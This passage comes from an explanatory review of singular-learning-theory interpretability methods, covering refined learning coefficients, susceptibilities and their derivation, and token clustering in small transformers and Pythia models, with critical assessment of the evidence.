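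Wang and colleagues proposed that the first-layer heads had stopped completing simple sequences themselves and begun passing information to multigram heads in the second layer. The two-layer model's drift away from the one-layer target could also have lowered the readings, so they looked for other evidence in three places.

Ablating heads at step 8,500 and at the end of training showed that their roles had changed. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped to complete words such as "transient" and "Fitzgerald". By the end, brackets and quotation marks had replaced those words among the tokens that ablating it affected most. Head 0:0 had predicted "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago", but by the end of training 1:0 had taken over that role, and 0:0 still predicted "ago" only at the end of words like "Santiago".

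The second was path patching, which isolates the effect one group of heads has through another. The target was 1:5, the head that closes brackets:

1. Run the model with the first-layer multigram heads replaced by their averages, and save the output of 1:5.
2. Run the model again on the same text with nothing changed, except that the saved output replaces the normal output of 1:5.
3. Compare the loss with that of the intact model.

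Everything else in the second run is normal, so any difference comes from what 1:5 receives from the first-layer heads. On artificial sentences with nested parentheses, the loss began to rise at about the time when 1:5 appeared, from the readings, to change role. The procedure also raised the loss on parentheses that were not nested during LM4, but by the end of training this effect was small. So 1:5 seems to handle simple parentheses without the first layer but to need it for nested ones.

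The third check used only the weights. A K-composition score measures how far a later head, in choosing where to attend, reads from the part of the residual stream that an earlier head writes to. If W is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, and M the matrix by which the later head matches the current position against earlier ones, the score is

‖M W‖ / (‖M‖ · ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. During LM4 the scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads rose together, and the scores between the multigram heads and the induction heads started to fall. Wang and colleagues call the cooperating heads the multigram circuit, and believe it is the first circuit for nested brackets that anyone has found in a transformer trained on ordinary text.

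The evidence for the circuit is good for head 1:5 and weaker for the other second-layer heads. Path patching tested only head 1:5, on one kind of pattern. The evidence for the others consists of composition scores and examples of sequences that one head stopped handling and another took over. In the additional runs, the multigram heads' refined learning coefficients always began to fall after LM2, which fits the account but does not test whether the heads cooperate. The coefficient was still useful because it drew attention to heads whose ablation results gave no reason to investigate them further, and later interventions supported the suspicion it raised. It could not have identified the circuit, because a fall in one head's coefficient does not show which other head has taken over its work.

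### Other small transformers

Later studies of small transformers have mostly used the ordinary LLC of the whole network, without refining it to single heads. They show how much researchers can learn about heads without a separate coefficient for each one.

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Einar and Jasmina Urdshals trained a one-layer, two-head transformer to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. It learned to sort within a few hundred steps, with both heads copying overlapping ranges of numbers. The heads then divided the numbers between them, and the LLC and the loss both fell. The LLC also fell without weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, so weight decay was not the cause. But the LLC fell slightly even in a version of the model with one head, so dividing the numbers may not explain the whole drop.

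The arrangement the heads settled into depended on the training data. In the standard lists, neighbouring numbers in sorted order were 4.7 apart on average. When the researchers lowered this gap to 2.2, the heads first divided the numbers between them but later stopped doing so. One head then copied every number and the other counteracted it, an arrangement called copy suppression. The LLC was considerably lower than for the divided heads, and the model did much worse on standard lists than the standard model did. Ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only slightly, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the head.

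*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used the whole-network LLC to compare two competing solutions to another artificial task, in which the model must infer a linear rule from examples. A model trained on few rules learns a solution tied to those rules, while one trained on many ends up close to ridge regression, a general method that works for any rule. The estimated LLCs followed the predicted trend and approached that of the general solution as the number of training rules grew.

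These studies, like that of Wang and colleagues, matched curves to structures after training had ended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, gives as its main reservation about the LLC that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happens. A bend in the curve is easier to interpret when a researcher already knows roughly when a structure formed.

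Structures can also form without a bend in the LLC curve. When the list-sorting model had three heads, the third switched at around step 5,900 from copying a small range of numbers to suppressing the other two heads. The loss on lists with small gaps dropped at the same time, but the LLC of the whole network did not reflect the change. A coefficient restricted to the third head might have reflected it, but the study did not estimate one.

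## What is a susceptibility, and how does it relate to a learning coefficient?

A data-refined LLC needs a separate sampling run for each kind of text. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measurement that samples using only the training data. It estimates how a component's average loss under small disturbances would change if the training data contained slightly more code or slightly more of a particular token, for example. The paper calls this rate of change a susceptibility.

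The name comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which its average magnetization changes as an external magnetic field increases from zero. In a neural network, the share of probe data corresponds to the field, and the component's rise in loss to the magnetization.

### From a shift in the data to a covariance

Suppose for now that only the component's weights can move. Let L be the loss on the training distribution and L′ the loss on the probe distribution. Replacing a share h of the training data with probe data changes the loss to

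L_h = (1 − h) · L + h · L′.

The localized posterior changes too, because its exponent contains the loss. Let φ be the rise in the training loss when the component moves away from its trained weights, and let ⟨φ⟩_h be the average of φ over the posterior for L_h. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) × (rate of change of ⟨φ⟩_h as h increases from zero).

The quantity φ itself stays the same as h grows. Only the posterior that averages it changes.

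This definition seems to require sampling from a shifted posterior, but a short calculation removes the need. Write the average as a fraction, ⟨φ⟩_h = N/Z, where Z is the integral of exp(−nβ·L_h − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²) over the weights and N is the same integral with φ inside it. Raising h changes L_h at the rate ΔL = L′ − L, so differentiating either integral brings down a factor of −nβ·ΔL:

1. The rate of change of N, divided by Z, is −nβ·⟨φ·ΔL⟩.
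2. The rate of change of Z, divided by Z, is −nβ·⟨ΔL⟩.
3. By the quotient rule, the rate of change of N/Z is −nβ·⟨φ·ΔL⟩ + nβ·⟨φ⟩·⟨ΔL⟩.
4. Dividing by nβ gives χ = −( ⟨φ·ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩·⟨ΔL⟩ ).

The bracket in the last line is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which is positive when the two tend to be high on the same draws. So χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL). Every average in it is over the posterior for the unchanged training data, so a researcher can sample once and use the same draws for any number of probe distributions. The trained weights also need to be at a minimum of only the training loss, a weaker condition than the data-refined LLC requires.

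A probe distribution that differs greatly from the training data tends to give larger susceptibilities than one that resembles it, so Baker and colleagues advise against reading much into differences in magnitude between probe distributions. They compute ΔL with a mixture that contains only 10% probe data, because the trained weights are more likely to be near a minimum for a mixture close to the training data. The covariance is linear in ΔL, so using this mixture instead of pure probe data only multiplies the exact value of each susceptibility by 0.1.

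The susceptibility is also a property of a probability distribution over weights, not of training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) contrasts it with how a network responds when its training continues after a change. A susceptibility predicts that response only if gradient descent behaves like the posterior.

### One token at a time

The probe distribution can be as narrow as one next token y in one context x. L′ is then the loss on that token alone, written ℓ, and the per-token susceptibility is

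χ_xy = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

The susceptibility to a probe distribution is the average of the per-token susceptibilities over tokens from that distribution. For example, a head's susceptibility to code is the average of its per-token susceptibilities over the tokens in the code. The average over the training data must be zero, because shifting the training data toward itself changes nothing.

Baker and colleagues also used the averaging rule to check their estimates, comparing each head's susceptibility to a dataset with the average of its per-token values on that dataset. With the 10% mixture, the per-token averages should be ten times as large as the dataset susceptibilities. The best-fitting line had a slope of 9.8, and the correlation was 0.96.

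Influence functions, an older tool, estimate how giving one training example more weight would change a model's loss on a test example. Their formula is nearly the same as the one for susceptibilities. If φ is the loss on the test example instead of the component's rise in loss, the susceptibility is the negative covariance of the losses on the training and test examples, which is a Bayesian form of influence function. Baker and colleagues' susceptibilities instead measure the effect on a part of the model.

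### Expression and suppression

The sign of a per-token susceptibility depends on whether the disturbances that raise the model's overall loss also worsen its prediction of that token. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) points out that the sampler rarely draws disturbances that raise the overall loss a lot, so the covariance mainly reflects mild ones.

To interpret the sign, Baker and colleagues split the formula in two:

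χ_xy = −Cov(φ, ℓ) + Cov(φ, L).

Baker and colleagues drop the second part because it is the same for every token, and call the first part the standardized susceptibility. If it is negative, disturbances that raise the overall loss tend to make y less likely, as one would expect if the component helps to predict y. They call this expression. If it is positive, the same disturbances tend to make y more likely, which they call suppression. The component may be lowering the probability of y directly or favouring a different continuation. For example, a head that completes "neither" with "nor" could suppress "or" in this sense. Other researchers identify "suppression neurons" from their direct effects on a model's output scores, but a preliminary comparison by Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between the two kinds of suppression.

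A component with one weight shows how the signs arise. Let the trained value of v be 0, and let the training loss rise by 5v², which is a curvature of 10. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the localized posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(30 × 10 + 300) = 1/600. For a bell curve centred on zero, the variance of v² is twice the square of the variance of v, which here is 2/360,000. If a token's loss rises by 10v², a curvature of 20, then

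−Cov(5v², 10v²) = −50 × 2/360,000 ≈ −0.00028.

The component expresses this token. If the token's loss instead falls by 10v² (a curvature of −20), the value is +0.00028 and the component suppresses the token. The table also gives the full per-token susceptibility.

| Curvature of the token's loss | −Cov(φ, ℓ) | −Cov(φ, ℓ − L) |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | −0.00028 | −0.00014 |
| +10, the training average | −0.00014 | 0 |
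| +5 | −0.00007 | +0.00007 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.00014 |
| −20 | +0.00028 | +0.00042 |

The definition gives the same result without the covariance formula. Mixing in a share h of the first token makes the loss 5(1 + h)v², so ⟨φ⟩_h is 5/(600 + 300h). Its slope at h = 0 is −0.0042, and dividing by 30 gives −0.00014, as in the last column. The steeper loss keeps v closer to zero, which lowers the average of φ. *Patterning* calls this average the component's "slack", and upweighting a token that the component expresses reduces it.

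The token with curvature +5 has opposite signs in the two columns. Any disturbance of v makes that token less likely, so its value in the middle column is negative, which counts as expression. But its loss rises more slowly than the average token's, so its value in the last column is positive. Researchers standardize their tables by subtracting each head's mean over all sampled tokens. This removes the part that is the same for every token, as Baker and colleagues intend, but it also removes the mean of the middle column. If the tokens are a fair sample of the training data, the result is the last column. A positive standardized value can therefore mean either that the component works against a token or that it helps with that token less than with the average token. Telling these cases apart requires a separate test, such as ablation.

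A slope in a token's loss has no effect on the susceptibility in this example. Suppose the loss is 10v² + 3v. Moving v one way makes the token more likely, and moving it the other way makes it less likely. The draws of v are symmetric around zero, so the 3v adds nothing to the covariance. In the earlier prose-and-code example, where the two kinds of text pulled one weight in opposite directions, the data-refined LLC on code was −2.6. The susceptibility to code is exactly 0, because the losses on code and on the training data differ only by a slope. Zero is better than a negative learning coefficient, but it gives no indication that more code would move the weight.

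### The link to the refined learning coefficient

At h = 0, nβ·⟨φ⟩ is the weight-refined LLC estimate from the previous sections. The susceptibility is the rate of change of ⟨φ⟩ with h, divided by nβ, so Baker and colleagues describe it as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. In their appendix's more careful statement of this connection, the loss that φ measures also changes with h, from the training loss to the loss on the mixture. But the susceptibility they estimate keeps φ on the training loss.

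The difference adds a term. Write λ̂ for the estimated LLC of the component on the mixture, and D for the change in ΔL from its value at the trained weights. Then at h = 0

rate of change of λ̂ = (nβ)² · χ + nβ · ⟨D⟩.

In the one-weight example, with the token of curvature +20, the first term is 900 × (−0.00014) = −0.125 and the second is 30 × 5/600 = 0.25. The estimated LLC therefore rises at a rate of 0.125, while the susceptibility is negative. Calculated directly, λ̂ rises from 0.25 at h = 0 to about 0.262 at h = 0.1, which is consistent with this rate.

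The signs are opposite along any single direction with a centred quadratic loss, because a steeper probe loss raises the LLC estimate and lowers the average of φ. So if a head has a higher refined LLC on code because its loss is steeper there, we should expect its susceptibility to code to be negative. The two measurements would then agree, although someone who took "rate of change of the LLC" literally would think they disagreed.

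The exact coefficient here is 1/2 for every mixture of the two losses, so its rate of change is zero. A susceptibility describes how an estimate of the coefficient changes with the mixture, at a fixed temperature and localization strength.

### Two sets of samples

So far only the component's weights could move. In a real network, Baker and colleagues define the average over the posterior for *all* the weights, and multiply φ by a spike, a function that is zero unless every weight outside the component is exactly at its trained value. Wherever φ appears in the covariance, the spike freezes the rest of the network. The average of ΔL by itself contains no spike, so all the weights are free there. The estimator is therefore

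χ̂ = −⟨φ·ΔL⟩_C + ⟨φ⟩_C · ⟨ΔL⟩_all,

where C marks averages over draws in which only the component moves, and "all" marks averages over draws in which every weight moves. To calculate it, a researcher:

1. runs SGLD on the training data with only the component's weights free, and records the training loss and the loss on each probe token at every draw;
2. runs SGLD again with all the weights free, and records the same losses;
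3. combines the averages as in the formula, and averages the result over several chains.

Baker and colleagues did this for the two-layer transformer that Wang and colleagues studied, at nβ = 30 and γ = 300. They ran four chains, with 200 draws each for whole datasets and 100 draws each for single tokens. The second set of samples can be reused for every component, but the first must be drawn again for each one, and this is the main obstacle to scaling. They estimate that one checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 attention heads, costs about $5,000.

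The second term of the estimator has a consequence for how one reads the results. What follows is algebra on the formula rather than a finding of Baker and colleagues. Any constant in ΔL cancels between the two terms, so one can replace ΔL with D, its change from the trained weights:

χ̂ = −⟨φ·D⟩_C + ⟨φ⟩_C · ⟨D⟩_all.

In the last product, ⟨φ⟩_C depends on the head but not on the token, and ⟨D⟩_all depends on the token but not on the head. The product therefore adds the same pattern across heads to every token's row of the response matrix, scaled by one number per token. Since ⟨φ⟩_C is normally positive for every head, this term shifts all the heads' readings on a given token in the same direction.

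The shared term can be larger than the one that is specific to the head. Suppose a network has sixteen heads, each with one weight like v, and that the training loss rises by 5v² for each of them. Take a token whose loss rises by 10v² for each. Every head helps to predict the token, and with the other heads frozen each would have a susceptibility of −0.00014. The estimator gives something else:

- The first term is −25 × 3/360,000, or −0.00021.
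- For the second term, ⟨φ⟩_C is 5/600 = 0.0083 and ⟨D⟩_all is 16 × 5/600 = 0.133. Their product is +0.00111.
- The total is +0.0009, for every head.

By the usual convention, all sixteen heads count as suppressing a token that they all help to predict. Subtracting each head's mean doesn't fix this, because that mean is zero over the training data.

The definition causes the reversal, so better sampling would not remove it. Mixing in the token holds the other fifteen weights closer to their trained values. The spike counts only the cases in which those weights are exactly at their trained values. These cases become more probable, which raises the average. The shared term therefore measures how sensitive the whole network's prediction of the token is, and does not show which head is responsible.

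How much this matters in real networks depends on the relative sizes of the two terms. Baker and colleagues found that a pattern nearly uniform across heads accounted for most of the variation in their per-token readings, and the shared term may be part of the reason. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each head's readings, then subtracts each token's average over all heads so that the uniform pattern does not dominate the distances between tokens. This also removes the shared term, but only completely if the term is the same size in every head relative to the spread of that head's readings. Differences between heads on the same token are therefore safer to interpret than the sign of any one head's reading.

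### Modes of the data

A token usually follows its context for several reasons at once. Chen and Murfet's modes make these reasons precise using the singular value decomposition from linear algebra. The decomposition starts from a table with a column for every possible context and a row for every possible next token, where each entry is the true probability of that token given that context. It writes this table as a sum of simpler tables, which are the modes. Each mode combines a pattern over contexts with a pattern over next tokens, and its singular value measures its strength.

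Suppose a sentence has just ended, and the next token is either a capitalized word or a new line. After contexts of type A the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and after type B they are 0.1 and 0.9, with the two types equally common. The table of these probabilities has two modes. One gives 0.5 to both continuations in both contexts. The other adds 0.4 to the capitalized word and subtracts 0.4 from the new line after A, and does the reverse after B. Gordon and colleagues analyze a distribution of this kind and call these the uniform mode and the contrast mode.

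A mode's strength reflects how common its pattern is. If a context always leads to the same token, and that token never occurs anywhere else, the pair forms its own mode, whose strength is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair that occurs once in 10,000 has a strength of 0.01. Modes in real text are broader. From tables of token frequencies in the Pile, Chen and Murfet found one mode that predicts "to" after phrases such as "in order", "in response" and "were subjected", and another that predicts a closing bracket after an opening bracket and a numeral such as "ii".

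Gordon and colleagues show that a per-token susceptibility is a sum over these modes:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − χ̄.

The sum runs over pairs of a context pattern α and a next-token pattern β. The propensity s_αβ(xy) measures how strongly the pair accounts for y following x, and depends only on the data. χ_αβ is the component's response to that pair, and depends on the trained model but not on the token. The constant χ̄ makes the average over the training data zero. In the example, the propensity for the contrast mode is positive for a capitalized word after A and negative for a new line after A, so a component that responds to the contrast mode receives contributions of opposite sign from the two tokens.

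This gives a reason to expect susceptibilities to group tokens by function. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their propensities are similar, and so are their readings in every component. But tokens with different propensities can also have similar readings if the model has not learned the mode that separates them, because its response to that mode is then close to zero.

The same sum applies to whole datasets, since a susceptibility to a dataset is an average of per-token susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues write the response matrix as the product of two tables, one for how strongly each mode appears in each data shift and one for how strongly each component responds to each mode. Nobody can compute either table for real language, because that would require the true probability of every token in every context, so they instead analyze the product and look for the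 few combinations of data and components that account for most of its variation. They hope these combinations correspond to modes, or at least to mixtures of modes.

The analysis cannot separate all the modes. With sixteen heads, each token has sixteen readings, so the response matrix has at most sixteen independent directions, however many modes the text contains. Different modes must therefore overlap in the readings, and their contributions to a given head's reading can cancel.

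## What have susceptibilities found inside language models?

Baker and colleagues examined the response matrix of a small transformer one direction at a time, which was practical because the model has only sixteen heads and so the matrix has few directions. Wang and colleagues had already sorted these heads into types by ablation, so Baker and colleagues could compare their results with an existing classification. They call the method structural inference and treat each direction as a candidate for structure inside the model.

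### Three directions in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues drew 20,000 random tokens from each of their Pile datasets, which range from legal opinions to mathematics problems, and estimated every head's susceptibility to each token. For each layer, they made a table with a row for every token and a column for each of the layer's eight heads. They standardized the columns and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction has a weight for every head, called a loading, and every token has a score along it.

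To interpret a direction, the researchers took the tokens with the largest scores, positive or negative, and counted how many fitted each of six patterns: word starts, word parts, word ends, spacing, closing brackets and induction patterns. A token completes an induction pattern if it and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the text, and if it follows that token at most 5% of the time in general.

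| Direction | Variance in layer 0 | Variance in layer 1 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word boundaries |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Brackets, less clearly |

All the heads have similar loadings on the first direction, so it reveals little about individual heads. Word ends, induction patterns and closing brackets have positive scores, while word starts and spaces have negative ones. Baker and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to divide the stream of tokens into words, one of the first problems infants must solve in learning a language. The estimator's shared term may account for part of this direction.

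The second direction has positive loadings on the heads of the induction circuit and negative loadings on all the others. The circuit consists of the two previous-token heads and the current-token head in the first layer, and the two induction heads in the second. Induction patterns have negative scores and word ends positive. Baker and colleagues conclude that the circuit expresses induction patterns while the other heads suppress them, and that the roles reverse for word ends.

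Here too, comparing heads is safer than making a claim about any one of them. On patent text, the readings for induction patterns shift upwards in the multigram heads of the second layer and, to a lesser extent, in head 1:6, which is an induction head. An upward shift is conventionally taken as a sign of suppression, so 1:6 on its own would seem to work against the pattern that defines it. Suppose that on some repeated name the readings are +1.5 in the multigram heads and +0.5 in the induction heads. Although every reading is positive, the name gets a negative score on the second direction because the induction heads' readings are lower than the rest.

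The third direction is harder to interpret. Closing brackets have clearly negative scores, and Wang and colleagues had linked three of the five heads with positive loadings (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) to matching pairs. A fourth, 1:4, seems to specialize in verb-particle phrases and the punctuation of web addresses, which could loosely be called brackets. Baker and colleagues claim only that the direction is somewhat related to bracket matching.

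### A known circuit in under 2% of the variance

The induction circuit is one of the best-understood structures in this model, yet it appears in a direction that accounts for only 1.83% of the variance in one layer and 0.39% in the other. An analyst who kept just enough directions to cover 95% of the variance would have kept only the first in each layer and missed the circuit.

Variance measures how much the readings change from token to token, and it is a poor guide to how important a structure is in the model. The first direction accounts for a large share of the variance because the heads respond similarly to most tokens. The second direction accounts for about 39% of the remaining variance in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1.

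The second direction is small, but it is probably not noise. The loadings barely changed over ten independent draws of 20,000 tokens per dataset. In all four models that Baker and colleagues examined, the heads in the circuit were the ones with positive loadings on this direction. The models started training from different random weights and have their induction heads in different places. A rough calculation suggests that this match is unlikely to be chance. The first direction weights all heads about equally and the second is at right angles to it, so the second has to give some heads positive loadings and others negative ones. Eight heads can be split into two groups in 127 ways. If each were equally likely, the split in a given layer would match the circuit less than 1% of the time.

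Baker and colleagues also checked these results using susceptibilities to whole datasets, at 29 checkpoints over training. The second direction, which now explained 10.76% of the variance, separated the second layer's multigram heads from the rest, and the third had strong loadings on both induction heads. They say the agreement with the per-token results is unsurprising, since the susceptibility to a dataset is an average over its tokens.

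The names for these groups of heads came from earlier work. Unlike the refined learning coefficient curves, each direction pairs a group of heads with a group of tokens, and the tokens suggest what the heads are for. But the researchers chose the six token patterns knowing that models of this kind learn induction. The third direction gives a better idea of what an analyst would face in an unfamiliar model. Without the ablation results, it would be a group of five heads and a mixture of tokens, including many closing brackets. So the second direction is good evidence that structural inference can recover a known circuit, but much weaker evidence that it can identify an unknown one.

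### What a response to code consists of

The token readings also help explain why a head responds to a whole dataset. On GitHub code, the previous-token head 0:1 had a much more negative susceptibility than the other heads, which might suggest that it specializes in code. Baker and colleagues compared its per-token readings with those of head 0:0 on about 163,000 code tokens. The space token contributed the most to the negative total, with an average reading of −1.89 in head 0:1 and −1.49 in head 0:0. That difference accounts for a little under a third of the gap between the two heads' negative totals.

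Spaces are common in code, making up about 43,000 of the sampled GitHub tokens, compared with 32,000 in legal opinions and 16,000 in Hacker News discussions. So at least part of this head's response to code is a response to spaces. The susceptibility for the dataset as a whole could not have distinguished this from a response to other features of code.

The same token can also have very different readings in different contexts. In scientific papers, the readings of head 0:0 for "to" form two separate groups, positive when "to" is an ordinary English word and negative when it is part of a mathematical typesetting command. Head 1:7 has positive readings for slashes in web addresses and negative ones for slashes in "either/or" constructions. Neither head was expected to be involved in these distinctions. This is early evidence that the readings reflect what a token does in its context as well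 as which token it is.

### Mapping the tokens during training

*Embryology of a Language Model* used token readings to follow the small transformer through training. Each token is a point whose coordinates are its readings in the sixteen heads. UMAP then draws these points on a low-dimensional map for each stage of training, trying to keep close neighbours together.

The paper names the map's axes after those of an embryo. The head-to-tail axis runs between tokens that the model's attention heads broadly express and tokens that they broadly suppress. The tokens form layers from back to belly that correspond to the induction circuit. These axes resemble the first two directions that Baker and colleagues found, but the map does not independently confirm those directions because it uses the same underlying measurement. If the estimator's shared term affects the first direction, it probably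 affects the head-to-tail axis too.

The map also contained a structure that earlier work on this model had not described. During training, a group of spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, grew out from the rest. The paper calls this group the "spacing fin" and interprets it as structure for counting spacing tokens. Ideally, the method would produce leads like this one, which nobody had thought to look for. But the tokens' positions on the map show only that the heads respond to them in similar ways. Showing that particular heads count spaces would require intervening on those heads.

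Models trained from different random starting weights developed in similar ways. According to the paper, this hints that the architecture and the data largely determine the arrangement. Gordon and colleagues also cite its finding that the average readings for patterns such as induction were small at the start of training and grew quickly as the model developed. This counts against the idea that the map merely reflects fixed properties of the text, since the text was the same throughout.

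UMAP can show clusters that do not exist in the original data if its setting for the number of neighbours is too low. Gordon and colleagues therefore use it only for illustration and find their clusters by a different method.

### Finding clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studied Pythia-14M. This model has 14 million weights, which is still tiny but several times more than the earlier transformer had. They sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and estimated a susceptibility for each token in each of 32 components.

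To find clusters, they linked tokens with similar readings into a network and looked for groups with few links to the outside. The measure is conductance, the weight of the links that leave a group divided by the total weight of links attached to its members. If that total is 100 and links with a weight of 5 lead outside, the conductance is 0.05. A random set of tokens has a conductance close to 1. The procedure is:

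1. Standardize each component's readings, then subtract each token's average over the components.
2. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours heavier links.
3. Pick a random token as a seed and take a random walk along the links, returning to the seed with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Rank the tokens by how often the walk visits them.
4. Go down the ranking and cut it at the point where the tokens so far have the lowest conductance.
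5. Keep this group as a cluster, unless it has fewer than 20 tokens or contains over 99% of the tokens that the walk reached.
6. Set the tokens aside and repeat with a new seed until less than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

Most early seeds land in a dense central mass, where no cut gives a well-separated group. The procedure discards the poorly separated groups it gets there until mainly the edges remain, and finds the clusters at the edges.

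The clustering produced 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each, so at most about 64% of the sampled tokens belong to one. A cluster needs at least 20 examples, so a pattern that occurs less than once in 39,000 sampled tokens cannot form one. The number of clusters also depends on the choice of text. Web pages from Common Crawl make up about 18% of the Pile but only a thirteenth of the sample. A dataset of automatically generated mathematics problems also makes up a thirteenth of the sample and accounts for many of the clusters.

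### What the clusters contain

Some clusters separate uses of the same token. Asterisks for multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks for italics. Opening double quotation marks are separate from closing ones, and slashes in dates are separate from slashes in fractions. Other clusters join different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or variable letters after a multiplication sign.

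Successive parts of a text can also fall into separate clusters. Web pages have separate clusters for the bracket that opens a tag, the tag's name, its attributes, and the name repeated in the closing tag. Predicting the name in the closing tag requires information from much earlier in the page.

The clusters show that disturbing the 32 components changes the loss on two uses of an asterisk in different ways. Gordon and colleagues take this separation of tokens by use to indicate distinct computational mechanisms, which goes further than the measurement supports. The difference could arise because different components handle the two uses, or because one mechanism is more firmly established for one of them. The study did not test the clusters by intervening on the model.

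Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote the descriptions of the clusters, and people reviewed them. To check the descriptions, the researchers took 30 random examples from each of twelve clusters and judged whether they fitted. Over 90% of the examples fitted in seven of the clusters, and only one cluster, for capital letters in names and abbreviations, fell below 75%. The researchers chose only some of the twelve at random and picked the others for their variety of tokens or as good examples of a type, so the check gives only a rough idea of how well the other 498 clusters match their descriptions.

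Gordon and colleagues set the sampler's nβ to 3, a tenth of the value used for the small transformer, and γ to 300. In any direction where the curvature of the loss is below 100, the draws then depend more on γ than on the loss, and could be little more than random noise around the trained weights. They tested this by setting nβ to zero, which leaves pure Gaussian noise.

| | Localized posterior | Gaussian noise only |
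|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Variance in the largest direction | 71% | 87% |

With noise alone, the components responded more alike, the clusters contained less varied tokens, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. Sampling from the posterior therefore contributes something. But noise still produced more than half as many clusters as posterior sampling, probably because the losses at the disturbed weights contain a good deal of information however one chooses the disturbances. Some of what the clusters show may therefore not depend on singular learning theory.

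### Matching the clusters with sparse autoencoders

Gordon and colleagues also compared their clusters with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are widely used and work on a model's internal activity instead of its weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the activity at each token as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognizable pattern. No sparse autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used existing ones for three middle layers of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features.

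The researchers took up to 30 examples from a cluster and ran Pythia-70M on about 60 tokens of text around each one. A feature counted as active on the example's token if its value there was at least 0.1 and at or above the 90th percentile of its values in that stretch of text. The researchers ranked features by their average value on the cluster's tokens and counted the cluster as matched if they found one that was active in at least 80% of the examples. They then measured how often that feature was active on examples from 20 other clusters.

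By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a matching feature. For example, a cluster of opening brackets after function names in algebra problems matched a feature that was active on 93.3% of the cluster's examples and 4.3% of examples from other clusters. Almost all the matching features were active on less than 5% of examples from other clusters.

The low figures show that the matching features are not active everywhere, but not that they make the same distinctions as the clusters. A feature that responds to every "the", for example, will be inactive on most other clusters. Some of the published matches seem to be of this kind. One feature matches three different clusters: "the" at the start of a line, "the" in "that the", and "the" in "to the". Another matches three clusters of indentation in code. A useful control would be to group tokens without using susceptibilities, for instance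 by taking every occurrence of one token, and apply the same matching rule. Gordon and colleagues don't report such a control, so it is hard to tell whether 50.8% is high.

The unmatched half is just as hard to interpret. Some of these clusters may be patterns that sparse autoencoders miss, and others may be mixtures with no real unity. But a cluster can fail to match even if the autoencoder represents all of its tokens. Suppose a cluster consists of "is", "has", "have" and "are" in equal numbers, and the autoencoder has a separate feature for each word. Each feature is active on a quarter of the examples, so none reaches the 80% needed for a match. Gordon and colleagues similarly note that several features are usually active on any token, while their method puts a token in only one cluster. Some clusters could also fail to match because the two models differ.

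Many unmatched clusters in the list group different words by grammatical role, such as auxiliary verbs after a subject or prepositions after passive phrases. Matched clusters are more often a single token in a particular setting, though there are exceptions in both directions. The comparison therefore seems to give less support to the grammatical clusters, which are the best evidence that susceptibilities capture a token's role beyond its identity.

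The researchers also checked only whether each cluster has a matching feature and did not check the reverse, so the comparison gives no estimate of how many real patterns the clusters leave out. The three dictionaries contain 98,304 features in total, and although many may be duplicates or of little use, 259 matches is a very small fraction.

### Larger models

Baker and colleagues did not expect principal component analysis to be enough for larger models, which learn more complex patterns. They describe their study as showing that simple analysis reveals simple patterns in simple models, and leave open whether more complex analysis would reveal complex structure in larger ones. Gordon and colleagues made a start on this by repeating their clustering on five larger Pythia models:

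| Model size (weights) | Components measured | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 32 | 510 |
| 31 million | 56 | 358 |
| 70 million | 56 | 254 |
| 160 million | 158 | 311 |
| 410 million | 410 | 241 |
| 1.4 billion | 410 | 249 |

The largest model has a hundred times as many weights as the smallest but about half as many clusters. It is very unlikely to have learned fewer patterns, so the count must depend heavily on the measurement. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in a larger space of weights, that distances between tokens become noisier with more components, and that responses to more patterns may blur the clusters together. Almost all the clusters they found in the larger models had a recognizable theme, but most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M.

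They also took the 510 original clusters and measured their conductance in networks built from the larger models' readings. It was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. Tokens that get similar readings in Pythia-14M therefore tend to get similar readings in the larger models too, so the clusters are unlikely to be accidents of one small network. Random sets are a weak baseline, however, because closing brackets in similar contexts should get more similar readings than random tokens in almost any model.

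This test can only follow patterns that the smallest model already has. To find patterns that appear only in larger models, Gordon and colleagues suggest applying dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, to the susceptibilities. This would let a token belong to several patterns.

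## Do susceptibilities predict what happens when the training data change?

Nearly all the results so far compare readings with other descriptions of the same trained network. But a susceptibility also predicts how the network would have differed had its training data been slightly different, and a researcher can test this by changing the data and training again. This is the most direct test of an attribution. Ablating a head shows what the head does now, but only a second training run can show whether a given kind of text made it that way. Induction head 1:6 had not been tested this way, so its high refined coefficient on code did not establish that code had shaped it.

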